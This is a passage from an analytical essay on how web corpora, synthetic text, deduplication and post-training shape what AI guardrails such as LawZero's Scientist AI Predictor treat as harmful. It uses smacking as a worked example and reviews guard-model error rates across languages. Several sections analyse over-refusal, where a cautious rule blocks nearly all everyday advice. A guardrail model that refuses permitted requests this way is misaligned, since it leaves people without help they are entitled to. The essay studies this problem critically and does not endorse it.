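FineWeb removes duplicate pages within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can appear in the dataset repeatedly. Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, and removing duplicates across the whole corpus would have left 58 million. Developers also choose how heavily to weight each source in training. For GPT-3, OpenAI gave English Wikipedia 3% of the training mixture, although Wikipedia made up well under 1% of the available text.

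After correcting for the errors of AI detectors, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was about 6% on American government and university sites and nearly 30% on ".com" sites.

Synthetic text can carry an earlier model's judgments into later ones. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to treat every smack as harmful, and ten thousand clinics, schools and bloggers publish articles on discipline that the chatbot wrote. A later crawler will find ten thousand pages under different names that all repeat one company's policy. The pages are some evidence of opinion, since people seldom publish articles they strongly disagree with, but much weaker evidence than ten thousand independent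 essays. Visokay and colleagues warn that older models increasingly shape the norms of newer ones. They measured how common synthetic text is, but not which judgments about harm it contains.

Developers also add synthetic text deliberately. The training data of *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, include machine-written textbooks. An earlier model can also influence which people's pages stay in a corpus. For example, the educational classifier used to filter some popular corpora learned from ratings produced by the language model Llama 3.

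### A tenth of the people and half of the pages

So the number of pages that express a view is a poor guide to the number of people who hold it. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people publish a total of 1,000 pages about smacking. A hundred frequent writers produce five pages each, and the other 900 people produce the remaining 500. Of the frequent writers, 80% think smacking is harmful, compared with 30% of everyone else, and all writers state their own view on every page they write.

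Next, a filter that ignores opinions keeps 60% of the frequent writers' pages and 30% of the other writers' pages, because the frequent writers' prose is more polished. Finally, other sites repost each surviving page by a frequent writer once, so the corpus holds two copies of it.

| Stage | Frequent writers | Everyone else | Share for "smacking is harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 900 | 35% |
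| Pages written | 500 | 500 | 55% |
| Pages after the filter | 300 | 150 | 63% |
| Pages after reposting | 600 | 150 | 70% |

More than two thirds of the town's text now expresses a view that about a third of its residents hold, even though nobody removed pages because of the opinions in them.

The size of the first jump depends on how much the groups disagree. If a is the share of frequent writers who hold the view and b is the share among everyone else, the difference between pages and people is

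(0.5a + 0.5b) − (0.1a + 0.9b) = 0.4(a − b).

The difference is zero when the groups agree, as they would about murder, and grows when opinion varies with class or education. In Haidt and colleagues' Philadelphia sample, 10% of the higher-status group and 80% of the lower-status group favored punishment in the case of the eaten dog. If this town's frequent writers answered like the higher-status group and everyone else like the lower-status group, 73% of the people would want punishment, but that view would appear on only 45% of the pages.

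The example leaves out another bias in real corpora. People write most about what they find worth arguing over, so a parent who smacks as a matter of course may never mention it online, while a campaigner on either side may write about it every week.

### Harms that had no name

Some harms barely appear in text because the people who suffer them have no word for them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls one form of this problem "hermeneutical injustice". A gap in a society's shared concepts keeps people from making sense of an important part of their lives, and the gap exists because people like them have had little part in shaping those concepts.

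Fricker's central case is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the early 1970s. A senior professor repeatedly brushed against her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. Wood developed back and neck pain, asked for a transfer, did not get one, and resigned. When she claimed unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She did not know how to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the claim failed. In 1975 Wood and a group of other women compared experiences and settled on the name "sexual harassment".

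Other philosophers, including Rebecca Mason and Gaile Pohlhaus, reply that people in Wood's position often understand their situation well, and that those with more power fail to take up what they say. On Fricker's account, a corpus may lack a clear description of the problem because none ever existed, whereas the reply implies that women were describing it to one another but little of that reached the newspapers and law reports that a model would later be trained on.

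Letters, novels and personnel files written before 1975 describe bosses who touch their secretaries, and secretaries who dread going to work, fall ill and quit. A model trained only on text from before 1975 could still learn from enough of these accounts that the conduct tends to lead to distress and lost jobs, and predict the same for a new case. In LawZero's design, the Explainer could propose the unobserved statement "she resigned because of his advances", and the Predictor could estimate its probability.

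Sabadin and colleagues make a similar argument about present-day harms. A stranger who writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old may be grooming her, while an older brother could send the same words about a surprise present. They hypothesise that systems will recognise such harms across languages if they take into account what a message does, given who sends it to whom. The test sets needed to check this for grooming do not exist yet.

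A model can predict the consequences of conduct without classifying them as harm. If writers of the time described the professor's conduct as flirtation and kept "harm" for injuries, a guardrail query about "harm" could return a low probability even when a query about whether the woman would be distressed and leave her job returned a high one. Designers can therefore catch some unnamed harms by listing consequences in H, provided they think of the right ones. But the model also needs to learn from descriptions of such cases, and the record of Wood's claim gave only "personal" reasons. Filters that lower the score of first-person writing, or delete pages containing the word "sex", make these descriptions scarcer.

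Models trained today can learn from fifty years of writing about sexual harassment. Their training data now has a gap where people in 2026 are suffering harms they have no name for, and nobody can list those harms in advance.

### What source and date labels can preserve

The source and date labels that Bengio and colleagues plan for communication acts would keep information that ordinary training text often loses. With good labels, a Predictor could distinguish fifty posts by one author from fifty posts by fifty authors. It could also recognise reprints and separate the narrow "bullying" of 1970s psychology from the broader word in use now. In the imaginary town, someone who knew who wrote each page could count each page by a frequent writer as a fifth of a page and every other page as 1.8, which would bring the share back to 35%. The labels would make this correction possible, but the design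 doesn't require the Predictor to weight people equally, since its task is to explain the records.

It is hard to label web text reliably by date or by author demographics. Dodge and colleagues found that the date of writing is often impossible to recover, so they used the date on which the Internet Archive first indexed a page. This date was available for about 65% of C4's URLs and could be many months late. Dodge and colleagues also considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to work out whether an author belongs to a minority. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographics at scale would amount to invasive surveillance.

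The name on a page may not identify who wrote it. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that an AI detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues describe the case and report no conclusive finding. Other labels depend on judgment. The database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled in 2025. Because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, 58.3% of American state-media pages in English count as controlled. The previous year's labels would have given zero.

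Labels also can't restore pages that a filter deleted or that nobody wrote. If only three people from a district of 30,000 have published anything, giving the district its fair weight means treating each of them as representative of 10,000 people. That works only if they think like their neighbours, and they differ from most of them in having published. Laws that make developers summarise their training data would not supply the missing writing, and even giving communities control over data selection would help only if it brought in new writing. To find out what the 2 billion people offline count as harm, somebody has to ask them, as UNICEF's household surveys already do about physical punishment.

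## How training turns many speakers into one probability of harm

When someone asks whether a practice is harmful, a trained model has to turn the text in its corpus into a probability. That probability depends on whether the model treats the statements in the corpus as samples of speech, as testimony about a fact, or as uses of a word that means different things to different people.

The answers can differ widely, as in an invented corpus of 1,000 statements on whether smacking a child is harmful. Group A wrote 900 of the statements and calls smacking harmful in 80% of them. Group B wrote the other 100 and calls it harmful in 20%. Together, the groups call smacking harmful in 740 statements (720 from A and 20 from B) and harmless in 260.

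### Predicting what the next person will say

After "Smacking a child is", an ordinary language model gives a probability q to "harmful" and, to keep things simple, 1 − q to "harmless". Training lowers the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next:

L(q) = −0.74 ln q − 0.26 ln(1 − q).

The loss is lowest where 0.74/q = 0.26/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.74 and a loss of 0.57. A model that output 0.9 would have a loss of 0.68, so training would lower its output toward 0.74.

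The best answer therefore reproduces the mixture, (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74. This is a good forecast of what a randomly chosen statement in the corpus says, though it describes neither group. If the earlier text leaves a probability w that the speaker belongs to group A, the best answer becomes 0.2 + 0.6w, so it moves towards 0.2 as the text sounds more like group B. It would be a mistake for a guardrail to use such a number as the probability that smacking *is* harmful, because the number predicts what people say about smacking, not how it affects children.

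### A thousand witnesses to one fact

Suppose instead that a model treats "smacking is harmful" as one hidden fact, true or false, and each statement as testimony from an independent witness who is right 60% of the time. If the fact is true, a witness says "harmful" with probability 0.6, and if it is false, with probability 0.4. Each "harmful" therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each "harmless" divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds,

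log-odds = (740 − 260) × ln 1.5 = 480 × 0.405 ≈ 195.

That corresponds to odds of more than 10⁸⁴ to 1. The model gives one answer a probability of almost 1, even though the corpus is split roughly three to one and no witness is much more reliable than a coin flip.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic version of this reasoning in 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. With 101 jurors who are each right 60% of the time, that chance is about 98%.

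The result depends heavily on what the model assumes about the speakers. In the table, a positive number favours "harmful" and a negative one favours "harmless".

| Assumption about the speakers | Log-odds that smacking is harmful |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 195 |
| Independent, each right 51% of the time | 19 |
| Independent, each group has its own accuracy, never below 50% | about 154 |
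| Independent, each group has its own accuracy, with no lower limit | 0 |
| Each source right 60% of the time, but group A's statements all copy ten manuals | −22 |

Assuming that the witnesses are nearly useless barely helps, because log-odds of 19 still mean odds of about 200 million to one. Letting the groups differ in accuracy matters much more. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to do something like this, and they include the author, venue and date in communication acts partly so that it can weight sources by their reliability. People can judge a weather service's reliability by checking whether it rained, but they can't check in the same way whether the effects of smacking a child count as harm, even when they agree on what those effects are. The model then has to infer each group's accuracy from the same disagreement it is supposed to settle.

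Two explanations fit the invented corpus equally well. Either smacking is harmful, and group A is right 80% of the time and group B 20%, or smacking is harmless and the accuracies are reversed. Both explanations contain one reliable group and one unreliable group, so group A's ninefold lead in statements leaves the log-odds at zero. If the model is not allowed to treat any group as worse than chance, the result again favors group A's view, because treating 900 lopsided statements as coin flips fits far worse than treating 100 that way.

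A model could break the tie by using each group's accuracy on other subjects. If group A's writers are more accurate about medicine, the model might give more weight to what they write about smacking. That is reasonable for claims about bruises or later behaviour. It is much harder to defend when the question is whether brief pain counts as harm, because it would give some people extra say for writing accurately about other subjects.

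### When the witnesses copy each other

Real text violates the assumption of independence. Suppose one person writes "harmful" and another reposts it. Because the second page always matches the first, the chance that both say "harmful" is 0.6 if smacking is harmful and 0.4 if it is harmless. The pair should therefore multiply the odds of harm by 1.5, as one page would, but a model that assumes independence multiplies them by 1.5², or 2.25.

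In the last row of the table, group A's 900 statements are copies of ten parenting manuals, 90 copies each. Eight manuals say "harmful" and two say "harmless", while group B's 100 authors write for themselves. The manuals supply a surplus of 6 for "harmful" and group B supplies a surplus of 60 for "harmless":

log-odds = (6 − 60) × ln 1.5 ≈ −22.

Accounting for the copying reverses the model's near-certainty that smacking is harmful, even though the corpus is unchanged. The odds are now about three billion to one that it is harmless.

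People can also share an opinion without copying any text, because they heard the same sermons or went to the same schools. If the correlation between any two of n answers is ρ, survey statisticians often estimate that the n answers are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at only 0.1, the 1,000 statements are worth about ten. By a rough conversion, the log-odds fall from 195 to about 2, which is a probability of 87%. Collecting more text of the same kind hardly helps, because the estimate never rises above 1/ρ, which is ten here.

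An ideal Bayesian posterior could account for all this, since its causal models may include reposting and shared upbringing as causes of what people write. Source labels would help with reposts, but shared upbringing is harder to detect. A Predictor that misses it will be far too confident in the views of the largest group of writers who share an upbringing.

### A separate sense of "harm" for each group

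A model can also assume that the two groups use the word differently. It then has to infer separately whether smacking is harmful in group A's sense and whether it is harmful in group B's, and each group's statements are evidence only about its own sense. If witnesses are right 60% of the time, the log-odds that smacking is harmful are 540 × ln 1.5 ≈ 219 in group A's sense and −60 × ln 1.5 ≈ −24 in group B's, so smacking is almost certainly harmful in the first sense and almost certainly harmless in the second.

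This keeps both answers, but it makes "Is smacking harmful?" an incomplete question. To return one number, the model needs a weight for group A's sense, and its answer will roughly equal that weight. Counting statements gives 0.9 and counting groups gives 0.5. If group B has more people but writes less, counting people could give 0.3. Someone has to choose the weight, because the right one cannot be determined from the 1,000 statements. It depends on what the questioner means and, in a guardrail, also on whose sense ought to govern.

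Training may never find the second sense, because the prior favors short theories. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer account of Scientist AI, ten extra bits of description cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. With accuracy fixed at 60%, the two-sense model makes the invented statements 1.5⁶⁰ times more probable than the one-fact model does, a gain of about 35 bits. The two-sense model therefore ends up more probable if describing the second sense takes fewer than 35 bits. If group B had written only ten statements in the same proportions, the gain would be 3.5 bits, and the model would probably treat them as mistakes about group A's sense. A conception of harm covers many practices, so a small group's writing on other topics would add to the gain. Even so, the groups that write least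 are the most likely to have their conception treated as error.

The problem is worse if the model can also adjust how accurate it assumes each group to be. "Smacking is harmful and group B is wrong about it 80% of the time" predicts exactly the same statements as "smacking is harmless in group B's sense and group B is right 80% of the time", so only other evidence can distinguish the two explanations. If some members of group B read a study showing lasting damage, believe it, and change their answer, they probably disagreed with group A about the effects of smacking. Others may accept every finding and still say "harmless", which suggests that they have a different conception of harm. Text sometimes contains such exchanges, though people who publish about smacking rarely say what would change their minds.

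### What Scientist AI assumes about claims

The Scientist AI design starts close to the one-fact model, since it requires the hidden variable "x is true" behind every record that someone claimed x. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper describes x as a hidden cause of someone writing x. According to the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to dominate the posterior because states of the world generally cause people's beliefs, so one fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can account for claims by many people in many settings.

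That is convincing for compounds. The fact that a smack hurts also explains why many people write that it hurts, but not why groups A and B, who both know it hurts, disagree about calling it harm.

However, the requirement is only a minimum, and the Explainer may add other causes. The 2025 paper mentions the author's intentions, and the causes could also include the author's religion, a manual the author copied, or the author's conception of harm. A Predictor that learned these well would be much closer to the model with separate senses. So the design does not require its builders to treat a majority as proof, but it does not guarantee that training will find the alternative.

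The Predictor must also learn what "harmful" means. The 2026 paper relies on compression for this, because the data has the shortest description when the claim and the hidden fact share one meaning. Bengio and colleagues argue that a divergent hidden meaning would add to the description length, would have to make up for that by fitting the data better, and would usually fail to fit all the related evidence. This is a good argument against a Predictor that attaches some bizarre meaning to "harm", but it gives much less protection against one that attaches the majority's meaning, because that meaning has the most text to fit. A minority's meaning has to make up for its added length by better fitting the minority's own writing.

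The paper imposes a safeguard called semantic coverage, which requires that the Predictor not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically rule it out. This helps if the designers had a reading in mind when they wrote H. If they wrote "harm" to avoid choosing a reading, the Predictor has no intended reading to preserve.

Another requirement is consistency between direct answers and answers that average over hidden statements. If X is "smacking is harmful" and z stands for the sense in use, the law of total probability requires

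P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), summed over the senses z.

Suppose a model's direct answer is 0.74, copied from the pattern of speech, while its average over the two senses is 0.9. Its answer then depends on whether someone asks the question directly or in parts. The training objective for Scientist AI penalises such inconsistencies. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current frontier language models, which get no such training, already satisfy the law when they have to infer the hidden variable from context. Consistency is worth having, but it doesn't determine how much weight each sense gets. A Predictor can satisfy the equation equally well with a weight of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 on group A's sense.

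### If "harmful" only expresses an attitude

Bengio and colleagues discuss the philosophical objection that their way of recording text must take a side on whether contested moral claims can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that a sentence like "torture is wrong" expresses an attitude and does not describe anything. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about one in five leaned towards non-cognitivism and about seven in ten leaned towards the opposing view.

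Everyone can accept a record that a particular person said "torture is wrong", whatever they think of the claim, because recording it does not endorse it. The paper treats "Red is the best color" similarly. It does not count this as a valid statement, because the sentence does not describe a property of the world that is either true or false, but it does count "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". For people who believe that contested moral claims have true answers, the paper adds that Scientist AI, like human scientists, has "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth". The paper's argument for accuracy covers only claims that are either true or false.

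This defence of the records works, but the guardrail's query about H is in factual syntax, and H has to be built from valid statements. A record that Anna called smacking harmful does not establish whether a smack is an instance of H. So the philosophical question still has to be answered, and each answer causes difficulty.

If "smacking is harmful" only expresses disapproval, then "the child suffers harm" cannot serve as H, for the same reason that "Red is the best color" is not a valid statement. Some philosophers who hold such views, notably Simon Blackburn, let people call moral claims true, but only as another way of endorsing them. On that view, a probability that smacking is harmful would have to express somebody's degree of endorsement. The Predictor has none, since LawZero stresses that it does not care about moral principles.

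The designers would have to describe H in different words, such as "an adult deliberately inflicts pain on a child" or "a child needs medical treatment". These descriptions are determinate, and anyone who reads them can see what the designers chose. Removing the evaluative words is harder than it may seem. In one of the 2026 paper's examples, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and H is "a severe mental-health harm" to some number of initially healthy users. Designers could replace "severe" and "healthy" with diagnostic criteria, but then they would adopt the conception of harm held by whoever wrote the criteria.

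### If "harmful" states a fact

If the claim is factual, something must determine which fact it states. If the pattern of evidence determines this, as the 2026 paper predicts, the most common usage may decide what "harm" means, because most of the evidence is text. If nine tenths of the corpus uses "harm" in group A's sense, the word would take that meaning, and group B's statements would be false by definition, however carefully its members argued for them.

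People expect many words to work this way. In an example by the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints, whatever he takes the word to mean, and he would accept a doctor's correction. Parents who deny that a smack is harmful do not usually defer in this way to a majority of writers or to a dictionary.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related difficulty for moral words in 1991. They imagined two communities whose use of "good" tracks different properties. If usage fixed the meaning, then when one community called an act good and the other denied it, they would only be talking past each other. But most people feel they would be disagreeing. Giving each group its own sense of "harm" has the same defect, because it keeps both answers but turns a real dispute about children into a confusion over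 vocabulary.

A moral realist can avoid this by saying that "harm" refers to whatever is really bad for people, even if most speakers are mistaken about it. The majority then has no special authority, but the realist needs some reason to think that the Predictor can learn the truth from text. The witness model supplies one only if speakers are better than chance and sufficiently independent. If each is right 40% of the time, the same arithmetic raises the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer with each page of text. An era in which nearly everyone approved of beating children would produce such a corpus. The paper's warning about moral truth is therefore accurate, and it is a large concession for a guardrail against everyday harms.

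### Asking by a named standard

Designers can avoid much of the metaethics by naming a standard in the question. "Does this act count as assault under Swedish law in 2026?" and "Would most members of group B call this harmful?" both have answers whether or not there are moral facts. LawZero expects the Predictor to forecast breaches of a given moral principle, so such questions fit its design. They also suit its records, which preserve who said what.

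The wording still needs care, because members of a group disagree with each other. In the invented corpus, a random statement from group B calls smacking harmful with probability 0.2. If the members' views are split in the same proportions, the probability that *most* of them would call smacking harmful is close to zero. A church's official doctrine may differ from both a random member's statement and the majority view. Somebody also has to decide who belongs to the group, and whether its standard is what members say now or what they would say after hearing the evidence. For a group that has published little, the Predictor should give an uncertain answer.

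The designers must still decide whose standard of harm to put into H. Suppose a Swedish mother living in Texas asks a chatbot built in California how to discipline her four-year-old. The guardrail could apply Swedish law, Texan opinion, the company's policy, the mother's own standard, or the one her child will hold as an adult. A Predictor can forecast the answer under each of these standards, so its forecasts don't determine which one to use.

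### Refusing when any plausible reading implies harm

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes a guardrail that collects the plausible interpretations of a safety rule instead of committing to one. It then estimates the probability that an action violates at least one interpretation, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give the reasoning and the mathematics for a closely related rule. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom, nobody knows which, has the correct theory. If the committee averages its forecasts of harm, a correct member in the minority may lose. If it follows whoever predicts the most harm, it can never underestimate the true risk. Since real theories are not equally plausible, the paper ranks them by posterior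 probability and drops the implausible ones. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least a fraction κ of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. (The paper calls this fraction α, which here already stands for the guardrail's threshold.)

If κ is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the rule guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the true theory always stays on the list, so the highest forecast on the list is at least as high as the true probability of harm. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 10% and the guarantee must hold with probability at least 95%, κ must be below 0.5%.

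The guarantee is less secure for conceptions of harm because it assumes that a true theory generated the data. If no conception is the true one, the theorem does not determine which conceptions belong on the list. Evidence may not help either. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper compares a theory on which H means that harm has occurred with one on which H means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, the two theories predict the same data, so their relative odds never change. In the invented corpus, "group B is wrong" and "group B means something else" also predict the same data, so whether both stay on the list depends on the prior.

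The cut-off determines which minorities the rule protects. With κ at 5%, a reading with 6% of the posterior stays on the list and can block an action by itself, while a reading with 4% has no influence. Protection also depends on how the model divides up readings. A conception with 12% of the posterior, split into four variants of 3% each, drops off the list, although it has twice the support of the 6% reading that stays.

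This can make the cautious rule less cautious than averaging, the method used in the 2026 release rule. In the parent's example from the opening section, the reply raised the risk from 0.10% to 0.12% on the narrow reading (injury) and from 20% to 40% on the broad one (any deliberate pain). With α at 0.5, averaging leads to a refusal unless the weight on the broad reading is below about 0.6%, because harm is so much more common on that reading that even a small weight on it strongly affects the average. At a weight of 4%, averaging blocks the reply, whereas the cautious rule with a 5% cut-off excludes the broad reading and allows the reply. Averaging protects minorities less well when the risk is already high on other readings. If the risk on the narrow reading were 10% with or without the reply, a 5% weight on the broad reading would raise the log-odds by only 0.10, which is below α, and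 the parent would get the answer.

Above the cut-off, the cautious rule favours whoever counts the most things as harm, and a conception that finds little harm anywhere never changes an outcome. Suppose groups A and B swap sizes, so that only a tenth of the statements come from the group that mostly calls smacking harmful. If the weights on the two senses follow the statements, the guardrail still refuses, because a reading with 10% of the posterior is on the list. The people who think smacking is harmless can prevail only if the weight on their opponents' reading falls below κ.

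With several broad conceptions on the list, the rule can block nearly everything. Advice on how to smack a child is harmful under one conception because it leads to pain, and advice against smacking is harmful under another because it leaves the child undisciplined, so the parent gets neither answer. If each of twenty conceptions objected to one reply in ten, independently of the others, only 12% of replies would be allowed. Real objections overlap, so the share would be higher, but adding a conception can never raise it. Voting rules that limit each group's vetoes according to its size would reduce this problem, but someone would have to decide who the groups are.

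The rule makes good sense for an engineered pandemic, since the victims are harmed under nearly every conception of harm and a needless refusal does little damage by comparison. Needless refusals are much harder to justify for everyday advice. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper found a similar trade-off in a simulation where nobody could dispute what harm was. An agent chose among ten levers of a slot machine that exploded if a payout was too large. With κ near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With κ near one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent.

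The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem and suggests that the agent could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Any competent mentor could do this for the slot machine, but mentors from Stockholm and Dallas might respond differently to a four-year-old who has just run into the road, and the designers would have to choose between them.

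## What trained models have been found to treat as harmful

Nobody has published a test of a Scientist AI Predictor, so the evidence about what machines treat as harmful comes from ordinary language models and classifiers built on them. LawZero's list of its own research contains descriptions of the design and one experiment, in which existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models detected disturbances to their internal activity. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components of the system. Bengio and colleagues leave tests of their data-sorting step and their assumptions about meaning to future work.

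Unlike the planned Predictor, chatbots go through post-training, in which human or machine feedback shapes their answers after initial training on the corpus. A Predictor trained on similar text would therefore probably share the biases chatbots get from their corpus, but might not share those from post-training. Many studies test only finished chatbots, so they cannot show which stage produced a bias.

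### Hateful messages and their look-alikes

Sabadin and colleagues compared moderation systems with native speakers on messages that language experts had written to be confusing. Some were harmless but looked like hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slur, swearword or explicit insult. The table gives the percentage of each kind that two guard models got wrong in five of the eleven languages. The Qwen3Guard results are for the larger of the two versions they tested.

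| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 9 | 61 | 1 |
| Spanish | 31 | 9 | 64 | 4 |
| Polish | 31 | 19 | 64 | 3 |
| Arabic | 29 | 63 | 69 | 16 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20 | 77 | 57 | 40 |

In English, PolyGuard missed almost no hate but flagged three in five harmless messages. It made both errors more often in Arabic, so Arabic speakers would have more of their harmless messages blocked and receive more abuse.

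Larger models helped only some of these speakers. In nine languages, the small version of Qwen3Guard scored a random hateful message above a random harmless one 65% of the time on average, and the large version did so about 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The rate rose from 55% to 59% in Arabic and stayed at 54% in Hindi. PolyGuard did no better in these two languages, although its developers had trained it on both.

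Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the systems judge harm largely by wording. That is true of the simplest one, a list of offensive words. It caught hate mostly through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms, and it missed every hateful message in the Arabic set. The conclusion is less well supported for the guard models, because their developers built them to screen chatbot requests under a broad safety policy. A guard model could recognize that a message quotes a slur to condemn it and still flag it. The human standard also varies. All three guard models matched native speakers in French, but the French annotators had themselves labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless messages hateful.

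The experiment did not test the hypothesis that systems would do better by recognising what a message does. Sabadin and colleagues predict from the hypothesis that such a system should match native speakers in every language it serves, and that its performance should vary less between languages than that of a system that relies on wording. They are affiliated with a company that builds moderation systems, so they have an interest in the answer.

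An earlier comparison was more favorable to the model. In *Annotation Alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate the 350 DICES conversations that a diverse group of Americans had judged for safety. GPT-4's ratings correlated more closely with the average human rating (0.59) than the typical individual rater's did (0.51). But when a conversation divides Black and White raters, the average may be close to neither group's view. The dataset was too small to establish whether GPT-4 agreed with some groups more than others.

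Other datasets cover harms specific to particular cultures. Banerjee (2025), in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, describes one that covers twelve main cultures, with a global set of questions and a local set. A small Llama model gave culturally harmful answers at rates that varied by region, and further training on preferred answers reduced them. But Banerjee expanded the question sets by prompting language models, so models helped decide what counted as a cultural harm.

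Sabadin and colleagues describe AfriHate, a dataset over which native speakers had more control. People familiar with the regional culture labelled hateful and abusive messages in fifteen African languages, and models' performance depended heavily on the language. Sabadin and colleagues also cite a project that collected prompts in several languages and separated harms recognised everywhere from harms specific to one place. This division would help a designer decide which parts of H need local advice, although local people may also disagree with each other.

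### The same dilemma in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models asked in a given language answer as its speakers do, which would adapt a guardrail to its users without special effort. The study covered 13 openly available models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of its four benchmarks, UniMoral, contains moral dilemmas that people had judged separately in each language. The researchers gave the models these dilemmas in each language and compared their choices with those of the human majority in the same language.

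F1 measures agreement between the models' answers and the labels by combining false positives and false negatives, and it reaches 1 when every answer matches. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Since speakers of each language provided the labels, neither bad translation nor English-speaking judges can explain the gap. On a separate set of dilemmas with Chinese labels, the models did best in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

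If a dilemma offers two choices, random guessing scores about 0.5, so a score of 0.32 may reflect trouble with the language or the instructions. The scores therefore do not show that the models hold Western views and impose them on Hindi speakers. The models' explanations are better evidence of a shared outlook. Farid and colleagues had a second language model classify the explanations of the best performer, Qwen3.5-27B. Reasoning from consequences, which they label utilitarian, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty was most common. An expert who checked 40 of the explanations mostly agreed with the classifications.

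The link between local values and the models' choices was also weak. The people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas had filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, including care, which covers concern for the suffering of others. Their care scores did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. But in translated dilemmas, wording associated with care made the models more likely to permit an act in four languages.

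An Arabic-speaking mother who asks a chatbot about smacking therefore can't assume that its answer reflects what Arabic speakers think. She may get the same reasoning the model uses in other languages, but with more mistakes. Even a perfect score on UniMoral would only mean that the model matched the majority in each language, and mothers in Cairo may disagree with mothers in Casablanca.

### What post-training changes

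Farid and colleagues also tried to find where such answers come from by searching the public training data of OLMo-2-32B for phrases that matched the model's answers. For 26,382 English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from the original corpus, 0.8% from a middle stage of training and 2.8% from post-training. The model was mostly not reciting, since only about 3% of the words in its answers were copied from training text.

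The matches do not show that the corpus accounts for 96% of the model's morals. Farid and colleagues warn that a match does not establish that a document caused an answer. Post-training data is also a tiny fraction of the total, so 2.8% of the matches is a large share for its size. And a few thousand post-training examples could teach a model which side to take while it still uses phrases from the web.

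Experiments that vary the post-training while holding the corpus fixed give more direct evidence. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained two base models (models with no post-training) on preferences that differed by political party, education or religion, mixing the two sides in eleven proportions and using five sequences of common training methods. On questions that the training had covered, the models exaggerated the lean of the mixture. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average exaggeration on one attribute was about 12 percentage points, enough to turn a 70–30 split in the training data into an 82–18 split in the model's preferences.

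On questions not covered in training, the base model Qwen3-8B leaned less than the mixture did, by 5 to 18 points depending on the attribute. If judgments of harm behave similarly, training could turn a modest majority among a company's raters into a firm verdict on the topics they rated, with a weaker effect on other topics. A chatbot could then give nearly the same answer every time about smacking, but much less consistent answers about sending a child to bed without supper, because only smacking was in the post-training data.

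Post-training can change a model's judgments even when it has a different purpose. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama model that had received extra training on machine-written text about compassion. They trained one copy to be a helpful assistant and another to write code, then tested both on questions about the treatment of animals. The coding copy scored 32 percentage points higher than the helpful copy in English and 26 points higher in other languages, although all the post-training data was in English. Ordinary helpfulness training had apparently weakened the model's tendency to treat animals as able to be harmed. The study used one small model with values that researchers had deliberately added, so values learned from millions of web pages may be harder to weaken.

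*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked how models' values changed during post-training. It defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance, such as support or opposition, across its answers to many questions about that topic. The first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers, largely set those values. The next stage, which trains on people's preferences between answers, usually changed them little, perhaps because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets often express similar values.

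This line of research goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys to nine models. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. After training on human feedback, OpenAI's models gave answers closer to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated Americans. The models also stopped reflecting disagreement, and one put more than 99% of its probability on approving of President Biden. Later experiments deliberately changed the post-training, which makes it much easier to attribute such a shift to the post-training data.

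A chatbot's answers about smacking are therefore poor evidence of what the Predictor would treat as harmful. Base models are better evidence because their answers depend on the corpus and the training objective alone, though they still only predict words.

### Models that have read only old text

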